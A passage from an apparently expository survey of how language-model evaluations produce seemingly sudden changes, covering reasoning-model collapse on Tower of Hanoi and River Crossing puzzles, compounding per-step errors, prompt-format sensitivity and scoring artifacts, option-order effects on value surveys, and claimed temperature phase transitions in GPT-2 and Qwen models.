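A transition that does not appear in the loss can also be an artifact of the measure used to detect it. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They report a transition from fragments to real words that the loss does not show. Some of their evidence comes from counting correctly spelled words. This count has the same weakness as exact-match scoring,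 because a single wrong letter makes a word count as incorrect.

Some phases of training begin gradually. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analyzed more than 1,400 checkpoints from transformers and two other types of network. Early in training, the models' log-probabilities most closely matched how common each word is. Later they matched the frequencies of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. These phases overlapped, with one correlation rising as another fell, and came in the same order in every type of network. Among the models trained for the study, predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across seeds and network types from step 80 onwards. Models can therefore develop very similarly overall even if the seed affects when each one learns a particular skill.

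## Long puzzles: accuracy that collapses beyond a certain size

A language model can also seem to fail suddenly when the model stays the same and the task gets longer. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported such failures in reasoning models, which are language models that write a long stretch of intermediate text, called thinking, before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave these models four kinds of puzzle and made each one harder by making it bigger:

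- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
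- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-thinking counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

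On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. They wrote more thinking as the puzzles grew, but less once they neared the point of collapse, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning skills that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

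### What a constant error rate looks like

A simple calculation produces a similar collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of the size of the puzzle or the moves before. Its chance of solving an n-disk puzzle is then

success = p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success at p = 99% | Success at p = 99.9% | Success at p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
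| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets every move right 99.9 percent of the time usually solves the puzzle with 8 disks but almost never with 12. The chances of getting each move right multiply, as the chances of getting each digit right did in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, and this makes the change look sudden. Plotting success against the number of disks makes the drop look steeper, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. Plotted against the number of moves, the same success rates fall fastest at the start and then level off, with no sudden drop.

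DeepSeek-R1's results are compatible with a constant reliability per move. It solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2 percent of attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at 9 disks. A reliability of 99.33 percent per move would give success rates of about 18 percent at 8 disks and 3 percent at 9. With a true success rate of 3 percent, 25 attempts would all fail about 47 percent of the time.

The failure is still real, because someone who needs the whole solution gets a wrong one. But a sharp drop in this score is not evidence that the model reasons differently on large puzzles.

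### Length limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. One objection was that long solutions exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000. Failure at 13 or more disks is therefore no evidence about reasoning.

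The token limit cannot explain failures at 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggested that models were cutting their answers short anyway. In one example, a model stopped partway through its list with a remark about keeping the answer from getting too long.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first wrong move occurred. With 10 disks, it was typically within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves, and with 8 disks, it was around move 40 or 50 of 255. Neither a token limit nor a decision to stop would produce an illegal move that early.

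Two other experiments support this. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models attempted the Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens and never used it all. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more.

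None of this rules out compounding errors. With an error rate of 1 percent per move, the first mistake comes at around move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is. Splitting the puzzle into short requests does not help, since a full solution still needs every move to be right. But a constant error rate does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

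Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out bad luck in sampling by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It then failed at 8 disks, slightly fewer than with sampling. This test is weak because there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle for each number of disks, so a model's accuracy at temperature zero can only be 0 or 100 percent at each size. A model that solves the puzzle in 18 percent of sampled attempts will probably score 0.

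Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple team had used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, which makes them impossible with six or more pairs, so the models inevitably scored zero on those. The revised paper leaves out the impossible puzzles, but notes that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

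Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, ten times each. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can keep crossing together and sending one pair back, so every actor always stays with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph that plots accuracy against that number alone can show a collapse that depends on the boat.

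### Accepting a program as the answer

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens.

This changes the task as well as the scoring. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a correct program isn't evidence that a model can work through the steps. That is a fair objection to treating the two tests as equivalent. But when they put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before, which suggests that the models had more trouble carrying out a plan than finding one.

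### Does accuracy per step fall as the task gets longer?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied execution separately from planning. They first calculated how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to s. If the model gets each step right with constant probability p and never corrects itself, the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

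A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step puzzle. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, a model has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99 percent, 6,931 steps. The last two models would be almost impossible to tell apart on a one-step test.

The researchers then measured real models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

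Accuracy per step fell over time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as susceptible. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate only because the text was longer. The Qwen3 models with thinking turned on showed no self-conditioning.

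If one wrong move counts as failure, self-conditioning does not make the collapse in puzzle accuracy any steeper, because it begins only after the first mistake, when the attempt has already failed. The score depends on the model's accuracy on each step when all earlier steps are correct.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how that kind of accuracy depends on length. They kept the number of disks at ten, supplied an algorithm, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for only the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, so the collapse does not require a larger puzzle. Across their tasks, they found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the data poorly. They propose instead that small errors in the model's attention add up as the text gets longer, and that the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold.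 Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly point, q. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both curves set to 50 percent at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
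| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accumulating errors produce a longer plateau and a steeper drop, even though the formula is continuous. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, including the Tower of Hanoi, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Even a good fit is only indirect evidence for the proposed cause, because the researchers did not measure the errors inside the models.

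### Failures on short puzzles and hard steps

Compounding errors cannot explain why models failed on short puzzles. A model that solves an 11-move River Crossing puzzle less than 5 percent of the time must have an average reliability below 76 percent per move. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake on this puzzle at about move 4, though it was nearly perfect on a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. They suggest that River Crossing examples may be rarer in the training data. Whatever the cause, this is a real weakness. The puzzle is solvable and easy to check, and neither the token limit nor the length of the solution explains the failure.

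On long puzzles, mistakes may be concentrated in a few steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy and asked for each move and the resulting position in a separate request. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every step. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On the hardest steps, when copying a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

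If a larger puzzle introduces one step that a model nearly always gets wrong, the model's success rate drops to almost zero at that size, however reliable it is on the other steps. This drop is sharper than compounding errors would produce, and it comes from the model. But the hard steps differed from model to model, so they do not show a general limit on what language models can do. The researchers suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these mistakes.

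Whether voting helps also depends on whether errors are scattered or concentrated. If a model errs at random on 1 percent of steps, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used one request per move and a form of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Voting fails on hard steps because the model keeps repeating the same mistake. In Checker Jumping with 13 checkers per side, o4-mini never succeeded with voting alone. Its success rate rose to 76 percent when Pushkin and Abbé also had it predict several moves ahead and combined predictions made from neighboring positions.

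### Newer models

Newer models can handle much longer tasks. On Sinha and colleagues' addition task, Gemini 2.5 Pro could process 120 numbers in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could process 432 and GPT-5 could process 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean that it got each step right about 99.99 percent of the time. With the method that combines predictions, GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of Checker Jumping puzzles with 17 checkers per side, which take 323 moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on Blocks World problems and that its thinking grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. Gemini 3 Pro therefore did not show the drop in effort that the Apple team had seen near the point of collapse.

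Sharp drops still occur, however. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 percent beyond a threshold that depended on the puzzle. They locate the threshold at the steepest point of the accuracy curve. Like the formula used to date BERT's transitions, this method cannot show that the change was abrupt.

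Utsho and colleagues also assume that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so they take an abrupt drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But under their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, p^(2^n − 1), accuracy also drops abruptly for a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to report accuracy on each move, given that all the earlier moves were correct. If that accuracy stays constant as the puzzle grows, the collapse comes from small errors accumulating over more moves. If it falls sharply at a certain size, the model has become less reliable at each move.

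## Prompt wording: large score changes from small edits

Changing the layout of a prompt, without changing its meaning, can also move a model's score by tens of percentage points. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random layouts per task that differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing and separators. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. In one example, where the task was to sort short passages into four categories, accuracy was 4 percent when the prompt had colons after "passage" and "answer", and 83 percent without them. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong categories.

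These are extreme cases. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. The gap can only grow as researchers try more layouts, because it is the highest score minus the lowest.

The scoring rule also affected the results. The median gap of 7.5 points comes from ranking the possible answers by probability. When the researchers instead required the model's output to begin with the expected answer, the median gap was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. This rule also reversed the result in their colon example, where accuracy was 61 percent with colons and 33 percent without.

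Prompt wording differs from the other control variables because it changes in discrete steps. There is no midpoint between having a colon and not having one, so one cannot ask whether the change is steep or discontinuous. Layouts also have no useful order. When Sclar and colleagues made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance. One can still ask whether an edit changed the model's answers or only how they were scored.

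### How a scorer can miss a correct answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. In one of their examples, from a reading test, the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". The usual scoring method counts shared words, so the model gets half marks because only one of the two words matches. If a different prompt happened to elicit digits, the model would get full marks for the same knowledge.

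Multiple-choice tests often use a parser, a short program that looks for the chosen option in the model's output. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, used one that converts the output to capitals and searches for A, B, C or D standing alone. If such a parser takes the first match, it records "It's a trick question: C" as A, because capitalizing the output turns the word "a" into "A". Parupudi also limited answers to eight tokens, so a model that began by restating the question would reach the limit before naming an option.

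Likelihood scoring avoids parsers by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. But one prompt in Hua's experiment asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B". A model that follows this instruction gives a high probability to "I" as the first word and tiny probabilities to A, B, C and D. If the scorer compares the four letters at that position, their ranking may have little to do with the option the model would go on to name.

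### Twelve prompts and a judge

To find out how much the scoring method matters, Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks. They wrote 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, with different instructions, option labels and answer formats, and used greedy decoding throughout. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and judged whether the two answers matched.

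On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

The judge also made model rankings more stable. The researchers ranked the models under each template and calculated the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the order is always the same and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

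| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, only the judge was available, and the correlation was 0.81. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, the conventional scorer, which simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, was as stable as the judge.

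Even with the judge, the rankings of the original four models on GPQA remained fairly unstable, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the researchers included all seven models, probably because the added models were easier to tell apart from the original four. A ranking of closely matched models can change with the prompt even if each model's score moves very little.

In the multiple-choice comparison, the conventional scorer used the probabilities of the options, while the judge graded text that the model had written. The improvement may therefore come partly from letting the model write its answer. NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because both scorers graded written answers.

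Newer training does not explain the difference, because scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 even for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. But Sclar's team mostly tested models without chat training and gave them solved examples, so Hua's experiment does not directly overturn the 2023 results.

### Could the judge be too lenient?

A judge that accepted every answer would make any model look perfectly stable. Average scores did rise with the judge, so leniency is a reasonable suspicion. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the judge wrongly accepts a share λ of its incorrect answers. The reported score is then

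score = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − a)

and differences between templates shrink by a factor of 1 − λ. To reduce a standard deviation from 28 points to half a point, the judge would have to accept 98 percent of wrong answers. Gemma 2 would then have scored at least 98 percent with every template, but its average was 90 percent. Uniform leniency therefore cannot explain the result.

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, counting ambiguous answers as wrong. On the multiple-choice tests, the judge's verdicts matched the students' majority verdict almost perfectly (a kappa of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On NarrativeQA, kappa was only 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more, and lenient judging could still hide some real differences on that benchmark.

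Judge models are less reliable when they have more room for opinion. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent instructions. Switching instructions changed one model's majority choice on two of ten questions and the other's on three. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a judge's prompt needs testing too.

### Near ties between options

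The students' marks also show instability that is not visible in the averages. Across all six benchmarks, only 73 percent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA only 52 percent did. The model answered the other questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and a better scorer cannot remove this variation.

Greedy decoding produces such flips when two options are nearly tied, as in the example of the seven models and the harmful request. If the log-odds of the right option against its closest alternative are 0.05, an edit that lowers them by 0.1 flips the answer from right to wrong, although the probabilities barely change. The same edit would not change the answer if the log-odds were 3.

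*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) used the gap in probability between a model's two leading options to predict which answers would change when the options were reordered. In a typical test, a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen question whose answer stayed the same about 87 percent of the time. Among questions the model got wrong in every order, the figure was 76 percent. The gap therefore measures how close the model is to choosing the other option, and not just how hard the question is.

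Rewording the answer options can also change which one a model chooses when their scores are close. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option by its most probable paraphrase. For a 1-billion-parameter model on an easy science test, this raised the log-probability of correct options by 1.50 and of wrong options by 1.79. Both became several times more probable, but only the 0.29 difference between these gains could affect which option scored highest, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

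Flips caused by near ties tend to cancel in an average. Suppose an edit changes 100 of 1,000 answers, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The expected change in accuracy is zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge fit this pattern. The verdict changed on 7 of the 50 questions the students marked, while the model's average accuracy barely moved. Near ties could produce a 65-point drop only if an edit pushed most answers in the same direction, as the colons in Sclar's example seem to have done.

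### Leaderboards under 26 test setups

Parupudi reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hua's team. He gave 12 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups. Twenty-four setups combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, and the other two used likelihood scoring. Gemma4-31b, which scored highest in the standard setup, ranged from 31 to 89 percent across the setups. Four models came first in at least one setup, though two of them did so in only one setup each, by margins of one and three questions.

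Parupudi calls a question fragile for a model if the model answers it correctly in some setups and incorrectly in others. He found that fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7 percent of the gap between models next to each other in the standard ranking. The models tied on questions that both answered consistently.

Fragile questions accounted for nearly all of the gap between models largely because almost all the questions were fragile. In the ten pairs with a gap, an average of only 154 questions, about 4 percent of the test, were stable for both models. If a gap were spread evenly across the test, fragile questions would therefore account for about 96 percent of it. When Parupudi pooled the questions from all pairs, their share was slightly higher, at 99.7 percent. However, a question counts as fragile after a single failure in 26 setups, even if the parser caused it.

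In the standard format, gemma4-31b's accuracy stayed between 87 and 89 percent across all six orders of the options, but it got only 80 percent of the questions right in all six. This would be expected if reordering flipped near-tied answers and the changes mostly canceled out. The drop to 31 percent almost certainly came from likelihood scoring rather than the order of the options. The two likelihood prompts also omitted the list of options, so the model had to do a different task, much like the cloze version of ARC, on which Llama 3 70B scored about 25 points lower.

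Replacing letters with numbers also reduced scores sharply. The best model reached 89 percent with letters and 63 percent with numbers. Parupudi counted unreadable answers as wrong and did not report them separately, so part of this drop may come from the parser or the eight-token limit. Four of Hua's 12 templates also used numbers, and Gemma 2's accuracy hardly varied across the 12 when a judge scored the answers. Hua tested older models with different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

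On factual questions, most drops of tens of points in chat models' scores seem to come from the scorer, or from a change of task that researchers mistake for a change of wording. Flips in the answer to a single question come from the model, although greedy decoding exaggerates them. The scoring rule can also affect rankings more than wording does. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) ranked 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, under six alternative rules, such as asking the model to eliminate wrong options. Four of them changed the ranking more than rephrasing the prompt did, though those four rules also test different abilities.

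### Sensitivity inside the model

A model's answer can stay the same while the calculation behind it changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 50 open models. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer each time. This let them write the log-odds as a sum of effects, each belonging to a group of words. For example, "green hand" has an effect that neither word has alone, because the phrase means a beginner.

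The researchers then made small edits, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". When the model's answer changed, about half of the important effects switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

These internal changes do not necessarily make the model's behavior unstable. If two effects of +2 and −1 become −1 and +2, both have changed sign but the log-odds are still 1. Effects that change this much may make the model's answer more likely to flip on other questions, and models with less stable effects did give less consistent answers. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and almost all models with instruction training were less sensitive than their base versions. Adding solved examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity.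 These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Sclar's team that none of these measures eliminated sensitivity.

### Questions about opinions and values

Alignment researchers often use questionnaires to find out what values a model expresses. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared such questionnaires with factual tests, using four model families and greedy decoding. It defined consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question.

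| Change to the prompt | Consistency on factual questions | Consistency on opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Average consistency was 0.85 on factual questions and 0.79 on opinion questions. The option-order figures need caution because the researchers tracked the correct answer when they shuffled factual options, but do not say whether they matched shuffled opinion answers by content. If they compared letters, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent whenever "agree" moved to a different letter. Without the option-order results, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, a slightly smaller gap.

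Small prompt edits can plausibly cause large score changes when a model's top answers are nearly tied, because a slight shift in probability can change which answer ranks first. Knowledge can make the right answer to a factual question much more probable than the alternatives, but nothing comparable separates "agree" from "strongly agree".

Option order affects models' answers even when experiments match those answers by content. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-trained models survey questions with two to five options, using five prompt templates. When a template reversed the options, the models' choices differed from those under the other templates on 47 to 51 percent of questions. Choosing at random would give 50 to 80 percent, depending on the number of options. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing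 the response scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost a full step on a five-point scale.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on different mixtures of survey answers, such as the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans. Models trained on a larger share of Democratic answers agreed with Democrats more often. But when the researchers reversed the order of the options in the test, the trend mostly reversed too, and more training on Democratic answers made the models look more Republican. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers. Training had changed their behavior, but anyone testing with only one order of options would have mistaken the change for a shift in values.

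A better parser or judge cannot solve this problem, because the scorer already identifies which option the model chose. Researchers can present each question in both orders and average the answers, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does, but the averaged answers may show little preference for any option. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which correcting for order and labels moved models' survey answers towards an even spread across the options.

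## Sampling temperature: claimed phase transitions in generated text

When two answers are nearly tied under greedy decoding (temperature zero), a small edit can change which one the model gives, whereas at a higher temperature the same edit would only slightly change how often each appears. Temperature therefore affects how steep the curve looks for any other control variable.

When a model chooses between two options at temperature T, the probability of one option plotted against the gap between their logits has a slope of 1/(4T) at its midpoint, so halving the temperature doubles the slope. The probability rises from 10 to 90 percent as the gap changes by about 4.4T, which is 4.4 at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.1. In the following hypothetical example, the logit for complying with a request rises from 0.5 below the logit for refusing to 0.5 above it over five training checkpoints.

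| Lead of "comply" over "refuse" | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 27% | 12% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

The model's preference shifts gradually by the same small amount in every column. At T = 1 the compliance rate also changes gradually, but at T = 0.1 the model seems to switch from refusing to complying. Under greedy decoding the rate jumps directly from 0 to 100 percent, the same discontinuity as in the example of the seven models.

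Repeating a test at T = 0 does not help, because greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time. That answer shows which option leads but not by how much. Logit leads of 0.5 and 5 give identical results at T = 0, although at T = 1 the other option would appear in 38 percent of answers in the first case and 0.7 percent in the second.

Greedy decoding can even pick the less common behavior. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens its reply with one complying phrase 40 percent of the time and with each of three refusing phrases 20 percent of the time. It refuses in 60 percent of those samples, but under greedy decoding it always complies. Some experiments cannot work at T = 0. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) looked for the point in a response where it becomes settled whether the answer will be right or wrong. They did this by cutting off the response's ending and having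 the model write a new one, which at T = 0 would always match the old one.

### What would count as a phase transition

Some researchers claim that generated text undergoes a phase transition as the sampling temperature rises. Language models tend to repeat themselves at very low temperatures and to write gibberish at very high ones. The dispute is over whether the text changes gradually in between or has a critical temperature, as a magnet does.

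One test is whether the change keeps sharpening as the system grows, which Bi and colleagues applied to grokking. A magnet's loss of magnetization becomes strictly abrupt only in the limit of infinitely many atoms. Physicists also expect fluctuations at a critical point to grow without limit as the system grows.

The natural measure of system size for generated text is its length. The probability of a given 300-token text is a product of 300 softmax probabilities, each varying smoothly with temperature above zero. There are finitely many possible 300-token texts, so any average over them also varies smoothly. A curve measured at one length can therefore be steep but not discontinuous, and a phase transition can exist only in the limit of infinite length.

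Sampling a single token cannot produce a phase transition either. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), the average entropy of GPT-2's next-token probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose steadily from T = 0.1 to T = 2.5, as it must when the logits are fixed. A collective change would have to come from feedback, since each token the model picks alters the logits for later tokens.

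### GPT-2: texts that get stuck in a pattern

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in a Large Language Model*, tested for dependence on length. They generated 320,000 texts with GPT-2 at each temperature and replaced every word with its part of speech. They measured fluctuations between texts with the integrated correlation

τ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²)

where N is the length of the text in words, m is the share of proper nouns in one text, and the angle brackets denote averages over texts. In other words, τ is the length times the variance between texts.

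If each word had an independent 10 percent chance of being a proper noun, the variance would be 0.09/N and τ would be 0.09 at every length. If instead half the texts repeated a pattern with 20 percent proper nouns and the other half repeated a pattern with none, the variance would stay at 0.01 at every length. τ would then double whenever the length doubled, reaching 1.28 at 128 words and 5.12 at 512.

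In texts generated by GPT-2, τ leveled off as the texts got longer when T was above about 1.5. When T was below about 1, τ kept growing up to the longest texts analyzed, 512 words. Nakaishi and his co-authors put the critical temperature at about 1. Two other measurements fit this estimate. Repeating patterns that strengthened with length appeared only at lower temperatures. The share of proper nouns at a given position settled within about 100 words at T = 0.5 and T = 1.5 but took much longer between 0.9 and 1.2, and physicists expect such slowing near a critical point. A Japanese version of GPT-2 behaved similarly.

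This is good evidence of a qualitative change in texts of up to 512 words, but it doesn't carry over to the limit of infinite length. GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time. If it kept writing and dropped the oldest tokens, its output would be a Markov chain with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Correlations in such a chain eventually die out, so τ would level off at every temperature above zero, though perhaps only after an astronomically long text. A strict phase transition would need an idealized GPT-2 with unlimited memory.

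Nakaishi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof. They also note that τ must be zero at T = 0, where every text is the same, so there could be a second transition at a very low temperature. Sebastián Bahamondes had earlier reported one in GPT-2 at about T = 0.1, but did not examine what happens as texts get longer.

### Energy and fluctuations in Qwen models

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, treated each token as a small magnet. The O(N) model is a physicist's model of interacting arrows, each with N components, and the arrows here are the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia text for 1,024 tokens. For each text, the researchers calculated the energy

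E = −(1/L) × (sum of t_i · t_j over all pairs of positions i and j)

where L is the number of tokens and t_i is the vector of the token at position i. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the reported energies are negative, which the sum alone can never be.) As temperature rose, the energy climbed to a maximum at about T = 1.2 in all six models. The researchers call this a second-order phase transition, in which the energy itself does not jump.

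Sun and Haghighat interpret low energy as a sign that the model perceives its text as meaningful. But the sum over all pairs equals the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, which does not depend on token order, so shuffling a text into nonsense leaves its energy unchanged. The energy depends only on which tokens appear and how often, and that mix could change quickly with temperature without any collective effect. The experiment also used a single text length, so it cannot show whether the change sharpens as texts get longer.

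In *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) also measured fluctuations, using the newer Qwen3 models. They generated 1,000 texts of 300 tokens at each temperature. Their order parameter, the quantity meant to distinguish the two phases, was the average token vector over all positions and texts, and it changed rapidly near T = 1.4. Their susceptibility, the variance across texts of each text's average vector multiplied by the text length, peaked at about the same temperature. It is built like GPT-2's τ, with token vectors in place of proper nouns. A third measure, the number of independent directions in which the texts varied, was lowest between about 1.3 and 1.5.

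Near the peak, the susceptibility followed

χ ∝ |T − Tc|^(−0.1)

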